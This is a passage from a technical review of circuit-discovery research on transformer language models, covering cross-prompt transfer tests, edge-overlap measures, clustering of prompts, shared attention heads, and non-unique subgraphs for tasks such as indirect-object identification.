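No result here isolates the effect of wording on a factual question. To isolate it, one could trace five wordings for each of several cities and calculate the overlap between graphs for prompts that share only the city, only the wording, or neither. The swaps could also cross wordings, by inserting Texas features from one wording into a question about Oakland in another. If the model answered "Austin" as often as it does when the wording matches, the features would have kept their role, even if the two graphs shared few other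 nodes.

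## Running one prompt set's circuit on another

In a transfer test, researchers extract a circuit from one set of prompts, ablate the rest of the model, and measure the circuit's faithfulness on a second set. This checks whether the edges that the two sets' circuits don't share matter, which counting shared edges can't show.

Write f(i, j) for the faithfulness of set i's circuit on set j's prompts. Rai and colleagues compare it with the faithfulness of the circuit that belongs to set j:

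shortfall(i→j) = f(j, j) − f(i, j).

Both terms use the same test prompts. Comparing f(i, j) with f(i, i) instead would confuse a change of mechanism with a change in how hard the prompts are.

Each pair of prompt sets can be tested in two directions, which gives three possible outcomes. If both directions succeed, each circuit contains enough of the model to handle the other set. If both fail, each circuit lacks something that the other set needs, which is the best evidence this test can give for different mechanisms. If only one succeeds, there are several possible explanations.

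The test is only informative if both circuits work on their own prompts. Of the 59 EAP circuits that Rai and colleagues scored on the prompts they were extracted from, 17 had a faithfulness below 0.3, and one scored −0.85. When such a circuit fails on another prompt set, the failure isn't evidence about mechanisms. EAP-IG did much better, with a median faithfulness of 0.90 and no score below 0.3, so the main results rely on it.

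### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues first applied the test to two tasks that have little in common, arithmetic and entity binding. In the arithmetic task, the model completes sums such as "10 + 50 =". In the entity-binding task, it reads which box each object is in, for instance medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and should complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine". The researchers extracted three circuits from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 600 prompts for each. One circuit came from arithmetic prompts, one from entity-binding prompts, and one from an equal mix of the two. Each circuit kept the top 5 per cent of edges.

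| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is almost useless on the other task, but a mixed circuit of the same size handles both. Of its edges, 28 per cent appear in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the arithmetic circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 per cent in neither. The extraction method had combined parts of two mechanisms, which was not apparent from the faithfulness score.

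A 5 per cent circuit can also contain many unnecessary edges. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed one includes only 43 per cent of the arithmetic circuit's edges, yet it scores the same 0.92 on arithmetic. More than half of the arithmetic circuit's edges were therefore unnecessary for that score, at least when the entity-binding edges were present.

The pattern held for all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG. Every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, while single-task circuits run on the other task scored below 0.30 in 13 of 20 cases. The pattern also held in GPT-2 small when they patched each edge directly. A circuit found from a mix of IOI prompts and repeated sequences of names scored 0.84 and 0.46 on the two tasks.

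The EAP scores, which take less compute, gave a different result for two of nine combinations. One was the pair in the table, arithmetic with entity binding in Llama. The mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it was in effect a circuit for arithmetic alone. Extraction can therefore mix tasks without any sign that it has done so, but it doesn't always.

This limits what a successful transfer can establish. Suppose the model handles some prompts in each of two sets by one mechanism and some by another. Each set's circuit may then combine both mechanisms, in which case the circuits will transfer in both directions. Two-way transfer is evidence that the sets draw on the same collection of parts, but not that any two prompts from them use the same parts. This matters for the inference from tested prompts to a new one because premise 2 concerns individual prompts.

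### Variants of the same task

Rai and colleagues looked for different mechanisms within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, arithmetic, and sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated series of names. Some variants changed the complexity, for example by adding a third person to an IOI prompt. Others changed the syntax, or replaced names with labels such as "Person X". They extracted a circuit from 600 prompts of each variant, tested it on 200 others, and compared only variants that differed in one respect.

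A small shortfall could come from the choice of test prompts, so they estimated a noise floor by bootstrapping:

1. Draw 200 prompts at random from a variant's 200 test prompts, allowing repeats, and score the variant's own circuit on them.
2. Do the same again and record the difference between the two scores.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the difference that 95 per cent of the repetitions stay within.

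A direction fails if its shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. The variants' floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points of faithfulness, with a median of 5.6. The table shows the outcomes for GPT-2 small, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rai and colleagues left out tasks that a model performed badly.

| Task | Pairs | Both directions succeed | One succeeds | Neither succeeds |
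|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In total, 100 of the 272 directions failed, far more than the choice of test prompts alone would cause. But these totals can't be used to estimate how often circuits transfer in general, because three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding. Many of those pairs also share circuits, since just eight variants give 28 pairs per model.

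The noise floor comes from resampling the test prompts with the circuit held fixed, so it doesn't show how much the score would change with a circuit extracted from 600 other prompts. Some of the failures may be due to the choice of extraction prompts rather than the variant.

Many of the shortfalls that exceed the threshold are also small. On arithmetic, where the floors are lowest, no circuit scored more than about 0.03 below the target variant's own circuit, but two of the five pairs still count as one-way. Even the seven pairs that failed in both directions include mild cases, such as the pair in Qwen that compares questions about the fourth and eighth items in a list. The eighth-item circuit scores 0.92 on the fourth-item prompts, and the circuit found on those prompts scores 0.98. The shortfall is 5.9 points, just above the floor of 5.3.

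The change from names to letter labels in IOI gives more convincing evidence. In all three models, the circuit for each prompt set failed on the other. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on prompts such as "Person X gave a drink to Person", where the circuit for labels scored 0.83. On the prompts with names, the circuit for labels scored 0.60 and the circuit for names scored 0.73. Making the answer a letter after the word "Person" changes which edges GPT-2 small needs, though a tester may see it as a trivial rewording.

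### The position of the item in question

Entity binding is a detailed example of a one-way result. Rai and colleagues used prompts that list eight objects in eight boxes and end with a question about one of them. The eight variants differ only in which pair the question is about, from the first in the list to the eighth. The table gives faithfulness scores for four of the variants in Qwen.

| Circuit found on | First item | Fourth item | Seventh item | Eighth item |
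|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Fourth item | 1.35 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Seventh item | 1.28 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Eighth item | 1.22 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

On prompts about the eighth item, the first-item circuit scores 0.27, which is 0.66 below the eighth-item circuit's 0.93. (The paper's main text describes the first-item circuit as falling from 0.93, but the full table lists its score on its own prompts as 0.80.) On prompts about the first item, the eighth-item circuit scores 1.22, higher than the first-item circuit's 0.80.

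Rai and colleagues describe transfer as weakening with distance in the list, but their figures for the first-item circuit look more like a sudden drop at the eighth item. That circuit's shortfall is between 0.22 and 0.30 on the second, third, fourth, sixth and seventh items, 0.05 on the fifth, whose own circuit is weak, and 0.66 on the eighth. None of the circuits for the first six items scores above 0.63 on the eighth, while the eighth-item circuit scores at least 0.86 on every item.

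One possible reason is that the last pair comes right before the question, so the model may retrieve it by a route that depends on recency. The circuits for earlier items would lack that route. This is a guess, since the scores don't show what the missing edges do. The drop is milder in Llama, whose first-item circuit scores 0.76 on the seventh item and 0.52 on the eighth, where the local circuit scores 0.91.

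Qwen's accuracy is 96 per cent or higher on the first, fourth and seventh items, so someone who tested only its answers would have no reason to treat questions about different positions in the list as different cases.

### Why edge overlap misses most failures

Edge overlap is not a good substitute for a transfer test, because circuits that transfer in both directions overlap no more than circuits that transfer in only one. Across the 136 pairs, the median Jaccard similarity was 0.54 when both directions succeeded, 0.55 when one did and 0.45 when neither did.

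Part of the reason is that Jaccard similarity is symmetric, so it can't show that one direction works and the other doesn't. Containment usually can, but here all the circuits have the same number of edges, so the share of circuit 1 that lies in circuit 2 always equals the share of circuit 2 that lies in circuit 1.

The count also treats every edge alike, although the mixture experiment showed that a circuit can lose more than half its edges without losing faithfulness. Two circuits can therefore transfer perfectly despite differing in hundreds of dispensable edges, or fail to transfer because they differ in a few essential ones. For example, Llama's circuits for "10 + 50 =" and for "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:" have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.35, but each scores at least 0.90 on the other's prompts. Qwen's circuits for the fourth and eighth items have a higher similarity,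 0.48, but each fails on the other's prompts.

The measured range is also narrow. Two equal-sized circuits with Jaccard similarity J share a fraction 2J / (1 + J) of their edges, so the three medians correspond to 70, 71 and 62 per cent. Circuits that Rai and colleagues extracted from separate halves of the same variant had a similarity of 0.58, or 73 per cent of edges shared. Changing the sample of prompts therefore alters the edge list almost as much as changing the variant. Random circuits containing 5 per cent of the edges would have a similarity of about 0.026. The overlap in every group is far above that, so exceeding chance does not show whether a pair transfers.

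Overlap does separate the seven pairs where transfer fails in both directions, whose similarities range from 0.30 to 0.48. But there are so few pairs, and the arithmetic example falls in the same range, so a low score is a reason to run a transfer test but can't replace one.

### Grouping prompts before extraction

A transfer test needs prompt sets chosen in advance. If a tester sorts prompts by template but the model's processing depends on something else, the test compares the wrong groups. Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which groups prompts by how the model appears to process them and then extracts one circuit per group. They call their version DCD-Cluster.

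1. Score every edge on every prompt separately with EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 per cent of the total absolute score, and record only which edges are in it.
3. Compress these lists to 20 numbers per prompt by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the lists vary most.
4. Sort the prompts into groups with k-means clustering, which places each prompt in the group with the nearest average.
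5. Average the edge scores within each group and extract a circuit in the usual way.

When Rai and colleagues gave the method unlabeled prompts from several tasks, every group it formed contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, for example, it formed four groups of IOI prompts and three of sequence-completion prompts. Each group's circuit worked on its own task and scored close to zero on nearly all prompts from the other task. Circuits from random groups of the same sizes worked about equally well across all the prompts, as expected from the mixture experiment. But this is an easy test, because prompts from different tasks also differ in length, vocabulary and layout.

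Within a task, the user has to specify how many groups the method should form. Its automatic rule for choosing that number typically produced about ten groups when there were only two or three variants. Rai and colleagues therefore set it to the number of variants, which nobody would know for a new collection of prompts.

With that help, DCD-Cluster put the two variants into different groups for all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in both directions. The groups' circuits showed a clear division of labour in four of these pairs and a weaker one in a fifth pair. Circuits from random groups showed a division of labour in two of the seven pairs. For the other 129 pairs, DCD-Cluster's groups did not consistently give a better division of labour than random groups.

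A clean split between groups is also weak evidence of different mechanisms. In Llama, the method perfectly separated sums written in symbols from sums written in words, even though each format's circuit works almost as well on the other format. The edge scores differed between the formats in some way that has little effect on whether a circuit works. In GPT-2 small, most ABBA prompts fell into one group and most BABA prompts into another, which fits the split by name order that Franco and colleagues found from signals. In Qwen and Llama, the two orders shared a group.

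Rai and colleagues present the groups as hypotheses, and the evidence supports using them that way. Researchers can use DCD-Cluster to find possible ways to divide a collection of prompts, but they then need transfer tests and interventions to determine whether a division matters.

### Shared heads in two different tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) was an early study that counted shared parts and also tested whether they interacted in the same way. It compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects in GPT2-Medium, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. A typical Colored Objects prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. An example with its answer comes first, so that the model replies with a colour.

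Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits by path patching and kept the top 2 per cent of heads at each stage. The circuits shared 25 of the 32 heads that appeared in either, a Jaccard similarity of 0.78. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and mover heads copy the answer. Between these two steps, IOI uses three inhibition heads, which steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, and a negative mover head. Colored Objects uses three heads that gather information about the object in question and steer the mover heads towards its colour.

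The model chose the right colour only 49.6 per cent of the time. The inhibition heads were active on these prompts, but they spread their attention over all the colours, so they did not help the mover heads choose. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, as they do to the wrong name in IOI. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and the change introduced no new errors.

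The rise in accuracy is not strong evidence on its own, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so directing it to the wrong colours was bound to help. Redirecting that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent.

The behaviour of the mover heads is better evidence. After the change to the inhibition heads, the mover heads' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The mover heads had not been altered directly but responded to the inhibition heads as they do in IOI, so the connection between the two kinds of head works the same way in both tasks, though the model normally makes little use of it for colours.

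A list of shared heads could not have shown this, and in larger models it could mislead. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task in two bigger models. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT2-Large and none in GPT2-XL. But five of the ten IOI heads in GPT2-XL played the same role on both tasks, four as mover heads and one as a negative mover head. A larger model has more heads that can do a given job, so two tasks may use the same procedure with different heads.

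### Swapping activations between templates

A transfer test shows whether the right parts are in a circuit, but not whether those parts carry the same information on both sets of prompts. An interchange intervention can test that by moving the circuit's activations from one template to another. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, did this for subject–verb agreement in pythia-1b, an open 1-billion-parameter model.

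Their circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns, the head carries the number of the subject to the end of the prompt, and eight neurons there raise or lower the scores of singular and plural verbs. Yao and colleagues built it partly by hand from prompts such as "The key to the cabinet". They measure how far a swap moves the model's preference with

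sufficiency = (G_base − G_swap) / (G_base − G_source),

where G is the average log ratio of the probabilities of the singular and plural verb when the base prompt is singular. G_base comes from the normal run, G_source from the prompt that supplies the activations, and G_swap from the base prompt with those activations in the circuit. On the original template, putting activations from "The keys to the cabinet" into the run on "The key to the cabinet" moved G from 3.48 to −2.29. A complete switch would have reached −3.48, so the sufficiency is 5.77 / 6.96, or 83 per cent.

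The researchers then took the activations from a different template. The table gives sufficiency as a percentage. Each comparison pairs a singular subject with a plural one.

| Template of the run | From prepositional phrases | From subject relative clauses | From simple subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase ("The key to the cabinet") | 84 | 97 | 59 |
| Subject relative clause | 78 | 89 | 58 |
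| Object relative clause | 72 | 82 | 53 |
| Simple subject, with nothing before the verb | 85 | 93 | 78 |

Activations from prompts with prepositional phrases work in prompts with relative clauses, and vice versa. The circuit therefore seems to represent grammatical number in a form the model can use in both templates. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than finding the same neurons in each.

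Simple subjects fit the pattern in only one direction. Activations from the other templates affect runs on simple prompts at least as strongly as activations from other simple prompts do, but activations from simple prompts move runs on the other templates only 53 to 59 per cent of the way. Yao and colleagues don't explain the asymmetry, though they mention the simple template's different structure. When no words separate the subject from the verb, the model has less need to carry number forward from an earlier token, so the circuit may hold a weaker or less complete version of the signal. The simple template also had only 32 prompts, while each of the others had 192.

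The circuit also accounted for less of the model's behaviour when the researchers added an adverb after "cabinet". Swapping the circuit's activations now had a sufficiency of only 42 per cent, even though the model preferred the right verb slightly more strongly than before, with G at 3.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the end of the circuit may be specific to verbs that directly follow a noun phrase. If so, the model carries grammatical number forward as before but reads it out through other neurons.

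### What one-way transfer can mean

One-way results make up 86 of the 136 pairs, so much of what the experiment shows about shared mechanisms depends on how one interprets them. Rai and colleagues offer two interpretations. In both, the broad circuit is the one that works on both prompt sets, and the narrow circuit is the other one.

The mechanism for one set may include the whole mechanism for the other, plus extra parts. Among Nainani and colleagues' circuits for repeated names, for example, the DoubleIO circuit consists of the published circuit and ten more edges. Alternatively, the two mechanisms may be distinct but share parts that happen to be enough for one of the sets. The broad circuit can then succeed on that set even if the model doesn't use it there. As in Wang and colleagues' toy example of two parallel circuits, a route can be sufficient without being the only one in use.

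Another possibility is that one circuit is simply better than the other. Some prompts give more accurate edge scores, and a circuit with better-chosen edges will transfer more easily. This looks like what happened with Qwen on lists of two items, where one variant separates the items with a comma and the other with a full stop. The full-stop circuit falls 0.57 short on the comma prompts, while the comma circuit has no shortfall on the full-stop prompts. A poor extraction explains this more easily than a new mechanism does, because the full-stop circuit scores only 0.45 on its own prompts, DCD-Cluster did not separate the two variants, and one punctuation mark is unlikely to change the mechanism that much.

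Differences in circuit size have a similar effect. In studies that keep the smallest circuit that reaches a target faithfulness, a harder set of prompts will usually need a larger circuit, and that circuit may work on more sets just because it leaves out less of the model. Rai and colleagues avoid the simplest form of this problem by fixing every circuit at 5 per cent of edges.

The successful direction can also be misleading. The shortfall only penalises scores that are too low, so a circuit that greatly exceeds the full model's preference counts as a success. In Qwen, the circuit for lists of eight items scores 1.98 on lists of two, nearly twice the full model's effect. Such a score could mean the circuit omits parts the model uses on short lists, as the published IOI circuit does on DoubleIO prompts. Penalising scores above 1 as well as below it would stop such cases from counting as clean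 transfers.

For the two name orders in GPT-2 small, the BABA circuit works on ABBA prompts much better than the ABBA circuit works on BABA prompts. With direct patching of each edge, the BABA circuit scores 0.94 on its own prompts and 0.93 on ABBA prompts, while the ABBA circuit scores 0.87 on its own prompts but only 0.54 on BABA prompts. This one-way result is harder to dismiss because both circuits work well on their own prompts, so neither is a failed extraction, and the BABA circuit's score on ABBA prompts is close to 1. EAP-IG gives the same asymmetry with lower scores. This does not conflict with the finding that the name orders use different signals, because the edges of the BABA circuit may carry one set of signals on BABA prompts and another on ABBA prompts.

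Further experiments could distinguish these readings. Extracting each circuit several times, from fresh prompts and at several sizes, would show whether the failure comes from the prompts or from one bad circuit. If the failure persists, one can run the narrow circuit's prompts through the full model while ablating the edges that only the narrow circuit contains. Performance should change little if the broad mechanism includes the narrow one, because the edges that matter are in both circuits. If performance falls, the model was using parts that the broad circuit lacks, and the broad circuit succeeded by a different route. Unchanged performance would not be conclusive, since other heads can take over from ablated ones, as the backup name-mover heads do in IOI.

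## Different circuits that do the same work

Some pairs of circuits transfer well in both directions even though they share few edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested how different circuits can look on the same task by varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits looked specialised for rare or common words, but the researchers found no matching difference in what the circuits computed. They call this "phantom specialization".

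### Copying rare and common words

In the task, the model reads five random words, then a sixth, then ten more, then the first five again. It should continue with the sixth word. The words don't form a sentence, so finding where the sequence appeared earlier and copying the word that followed gives the right answer whichever words are used.

Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words by their frequency in the Pythia models' training text. They used four frequency bands of 703 words each, matched for word length, and a control condition that mixed the bands in proportion to frequency. For each of the five conditions, they drew three fresh samples of words and generated 1,500 prompts from each sample. They then ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

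The four larger models gave the right word at least 92.9 per cent of the time in every band, so all the bands were about equally easy for them. The 70M model was right only 30 to 67 per cent of the time, which makes its results less reliable. In the larger models, every circuit kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy.

The circuits did seem to depend on frequency. In the 1.4B model, circuits for the lowest band kept 3.2 per cent of the edges and circuits for the highest band kept 2.5 per cent. Circuits from the two lower bands scored 92.1 per cent on prompts from the two higher bands, but only 71.7 per cent in the other direction. Circuits from the same band also overlapped more than circuits from different bands:

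| Model | Jaccard similarity, same band | Jaccard similarity, different bands | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

The confidence intervals for all five gaps exclude zero, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC keeps. But most of the disagreement also appears between repeats within the same frequency band. In the 1.4B model, the distance between two circuits (1 minus their Jaccard similarity) is 0.634 for different bands and 0.615 for the same band, which is 97 per cent as large. Someone who extracted only one circuit per band couldn't make this comparison and might attribute the whole 0.634 to frequency.

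### Edges that only some circuits include

The researchers next counted how many of the five conditions each edge appeared in. Edges found in all five, called the universal core, make up on average 74 per cent of a circuit in the 70M model but only 27 per cent in the 1.4B model. Edges found in just one condition are unstable, since 87 to 93 per cent of them appear in only one of the three samples.

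If the other edges were specialised for frequency, they should help most on the band they came from. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the universal core alone, added further edges from one band's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the band's own prompts.

A value of 1 means the added edges help equally everywhere, and a value near 0 means they help only on their own band.

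| Model | Universal core's share of circuit accuracy | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 71% | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 67% | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 53% | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 45% | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 14% | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.028. Edges from a circuit for rare words therefore improve accuracy more than random edges do, but they help almost as much on common words as on rare ones.

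The paper describes the edges added in this test as found in only one condition, but its figures make more sense if the test added every edge outside the universal core, including those that several bands share. In every model, the gain on the band's own prompts equals the whole gap between the universal core and the complete circuit, yet the paper also reports that single-condition edges contribute almost nothing. If the test did add all the edges outside the core, the result still shows that complete circuits lose only 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy on other bands, but it is weaker evidence about the edges unique to one band.

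The circuits seem to have more in common than the universal core captures. That core recovers only 14 to 71 per cent of circuit accuracy, but a core made of the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovers at least 99 per cent in every model above 70M.

A made-up example shows how the two cores can differ so much. Suppose copying needs a path of four edges, and each extraction keeps each edge independently with probability 0.9. An edge appears in all five conditions with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the universal core contains the complete path only 12 per cent of the time (0.59⁴). An edge appears in at least three conditions with probability 0.99, so the majority core contains the complete path 97 per cent of the time. A single circuit contains the complete path 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴), so a strict intersection can break a path that most of the circuits include.

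The universal core also contains a disproportionately large share of the heads known to do this kind of copying. In the 1.4B model, it includes all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the word the model should copy.

### Edge-level and source-level tests

A test can hide these differences if it runs more of the model than the circuit contains. Suppose a head sends its output to 40 later parts and the circuit includes two of those connections, or edges. An edge-level test keeps the two and ablates the other 38. A source-level test keeps all 40, because the head is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

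Measured accuracy depends heavily on whether the circuit is tested at edge level or source level. In the 1.4B model, the universal core scores about 0.12 at edge level and 0.85 higher at source level. In the 70M model, the difference is 0.22. An incomplete circuit can therefore look almost perfect when the test restores its missing connections.

Source-level testing also makes two circuits with the same sources but different edges identical, so comparing them this way cannot show whether the differing edges matter. Large circuits are especially likely to have the same sources because they include at least one edge from most parts of the model.

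### How well the result holds up

The small advantage on a circuit's own band was statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to their ablation method, which replaced activations with values from a corrupted prompt, because the advantage disappeared when they used zeros instead. But a slight specialisation remains possible. Using zeros left the three largest models close to chance, so there was little accuracy left to compare. With average activations, the estimated advantage in those models was 0.048 to 0.069, which was larger than before but not statistically significant.

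They also tried an interchange intervention. They copied the residual stream at the final token from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. In models above 70M it did so at least 94 per cent of the time, and changing band made a difference of at most 0.004. However, these figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in the 160M and 410M models. By then the residual stream nearly contains the finished answer, so copying it would transfer the answer however the model had found it. The result shows that the model stores the answer in a similar form for rare and common words, but not that it finds the answer in the same way.

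Word frequency changes the timing of the computation. When the researchers read off the model's prediction after each layer, it settled 78 to 90 per cent of the way through the layers for low-frequency words and 61 to 72 per cent for high-frequency ones. The extracted circuits showed the same delay. Two runs can therefore use the same circuit but differ in timing, which a list of edges does not record.

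The researchers trained ten small models on a task with two rules to check that their method could detect different mechanisms at all. Each prompt opens with a cue. Under one cue, the model must find the query word earlier in the prompt and copy the word after it. Under the other, it must ignore the prompt and give the query word's partner from a table it memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads damaged the copying but not the recall, and ablating MLP blocks did the reverse. This gave the researchers evidence of two mechanisms before they extracted any circuits.

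In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had a similarity of 0.21, and the parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other (transfer efficiency −0.06). The method can therefore detect a large difference. But one rule depends on attention and the other on MLP blocks, so this control doesn't show that the method would distinguish two similar routes in an ordinary language model.

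A smaller replication used subject–verb agreement, with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. On the three bands matched for word length, transfer efficiency was 94 to 99 per cent, and circuits had a statistically significant advantage on their own band only in the 410M model. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all the accuracy. But circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger, and transfer was better in the opposite direction in four of the five models. The one-way pattern in the copying task therefore probably resulted from circuit size.

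None of these experiments extracted separate circuits for separate token positions, or circuits made of features. If two bands used the same edge at different positions, the transfer tests would not detect the difference. In an indirect check, the importance of shared edges was spread over positions slightly differently between bands, and this difference was larger than the variation between repeats. The model might also send different signals along the same edges for different bands, as GPT-2 small does for the two name orders. Finally, changing word frequency is a mild change, whereas in Rai and colleagues' experiments, changing a task's wording or layout often made one variant's circuit fail on another's prompts.

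### Two nearly separate circuits for IOI

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for different circuits that do the same task. Each circuit, which they call a sheaf, is a subgraph that can do the task when every other edge is set to zero. This is stricter than the usual test, which fills the other edges with activations from another prompt, because those activations still carry general information about the kind of text the model is reading.

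Their search gives each edge e an adjustable score l_e, which a function σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to reduce a total penalty. The search incurs a penalty for wrong answers, for using many edges, and for leaving behind a remainder that can still do the task. After finding one subgraph R, the researchers add a penalty for using its edges again,

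(1/|E|) × Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in R,

where |E| is the number of edges in the model. The next search therefore avoids the edges in R unless they help enough to justify the penalty.

In GPT-2 small, searching with an overlap penalty produced two IOI subgraphs with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both preferred the right name on every test prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard similarity of 0.041. Two random subgraphs of the same sizes would share about 46 edges and have a similarity of 0.019, so the overlap is low but about twice the chance level. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points found subgraphs with a similarity of 0.185. On eight other sets of test prompts, covering grammar and code, the pairs found with the penalty had similarities of 0.051 to 0.110 and accuracies above 91 per cent.

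The two IOI subgraphs have a node similarity of 0.64. Randomly chosen sets of the same number of nodes would score about 0.54, so this is only modest evidence that the subgraphs use the same parts.

Chen and colleagues then ran 20 penalised searches for IOI. The subgraphs used 7,382 different edges in total, of which only 11 appeared in all 20. They interpret this as evidence against a common core, but the set of edges shared by all 20 noisy searches would shrink even if most of the searches found the same core, as the Pythia results show. Those 11 edges alone also produce the right name more than 90 per cent of the time.

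### The three-edge subgraph

Starting from those 11 edges, the researchers found three that give 86.7 per cent accuracy with everything else set to zero. They form a chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), then to the output.

The wiring suggests how such a small subgraph could do the task. The queries and keys of head 10.7, which determine where it attends, both receive zero at every token, so every token gets the same attention score and the head attends evenly across the prompt. Wang and colleagues classified 10.7 as a negative name-mover head, which lowers the output score of any name it attends to. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so even attention would lower the score of "John" more than that of "Mary", leaving the correct name ahead.

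If this explanation is correct, the subgraph answers by counting names, using head 10.7, which normally lowers the right answer's score. One could test this by measuring what the head attends to in the isolated subgraph and how it changes each name's score.

Chen and colleagues used the three edges to test whether any part of an IOI circuit is indispensable. Accuracy stayed above 99 per cent when they removed any one of the edges from the full model, but fell to about 31 per cent when they removed any two. The edges form a single chain, so removing one already stops information passing along it. The drop after removing a second must therefore involve other paths through the same edges.

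When the researchers excluded all three edges from the search, it found no IOI subgraph with more than 80 per cent accuracy. It did find good subgraphs without them for ABBA and BABA prompts separately. Chen and colleagues conclude that the edges are indispensable only for the combined task. But fixing the name order makes the task easier, because the right answer is always the first name on ABBA prompts and the second on BABA prompts. A subgraph can therefore succeed on either set without detecting which name is repeated. The separate searches may have found solutions to two simpler tasks rather than alternative ways to do IOI.

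### Why different sets of edges can give the same answer

Chen and colleagues explain non-uniqueness by superposition, here meaning that many parts add their contributions to the same residual stream. A later part of the model receives only the total, and different contributions can add up to nearly the same total. Suppose six edges make these invented contributions to the preference for the right name on two prompts:

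| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| c | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Sum of a, b and c | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| d | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| e | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| f | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Sum of d, e and f | 2.9 | 3.1 |

The two sets share no edges, but their sums differ by only 0.1 on each prompt. Both put the right name ahead by a wide margin, so an accuracy test would not distinguish them.

Such near matches become unavoidable when there are enough edges to choose from. There are about 30 million ways to choose 10 edges from 30. If each edge contributes between 0 and 1 on each of two prompts, each set's total on each prompt lies between 0 and 10. Dividing that range into steps of 0.1 gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible pairs of rounded totals, so at least 3,000 sets must share the same pair. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of count in their proof, then add a condition under which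 two of the matching sets must also have few edges in common.

With four prompts instead of two, there would be 100 million combinations of rounded sums and only 30 million sets of edges, so a match would no longer be guaranteed. A larger model has far more sets of edges, but a realistic task also has far more prompts.

The proof also assumes that the effects of individual edges add together, which is only approximately true because later layers respond non-linearly to earlier ones. The count shows only that two sets behave alike, and both could give the same wrong answer, so the proof separately assumes that their outputs stay close to the full model's. The argument makes it plausible that many good subgraphs exist, but the evidence that they do comes from the searches.

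### Whether the model uses both subgraphs

A subgraph that can do a task alone may not be what the model uses in a normal run. Searching 32,491 edges for a combination that gives right answers is itself a kind of training. With everything else set to zero, the search may find a combination that works only under that condition. The three-edge subgraph looks like an example, because in a normal run head 10.7 receives queries and keys and doesn't attend evenly.

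Chen and colleagues hold the opposite view, that several subgraphs for the same task are active during normal operation. They distinguish these subgraphs from backup heads, which become important only after other heads fail. As evidence that each subgraph matters, they report that removing either of two subgraphs from the model reduces IOI accuracy to about 46 per cent.

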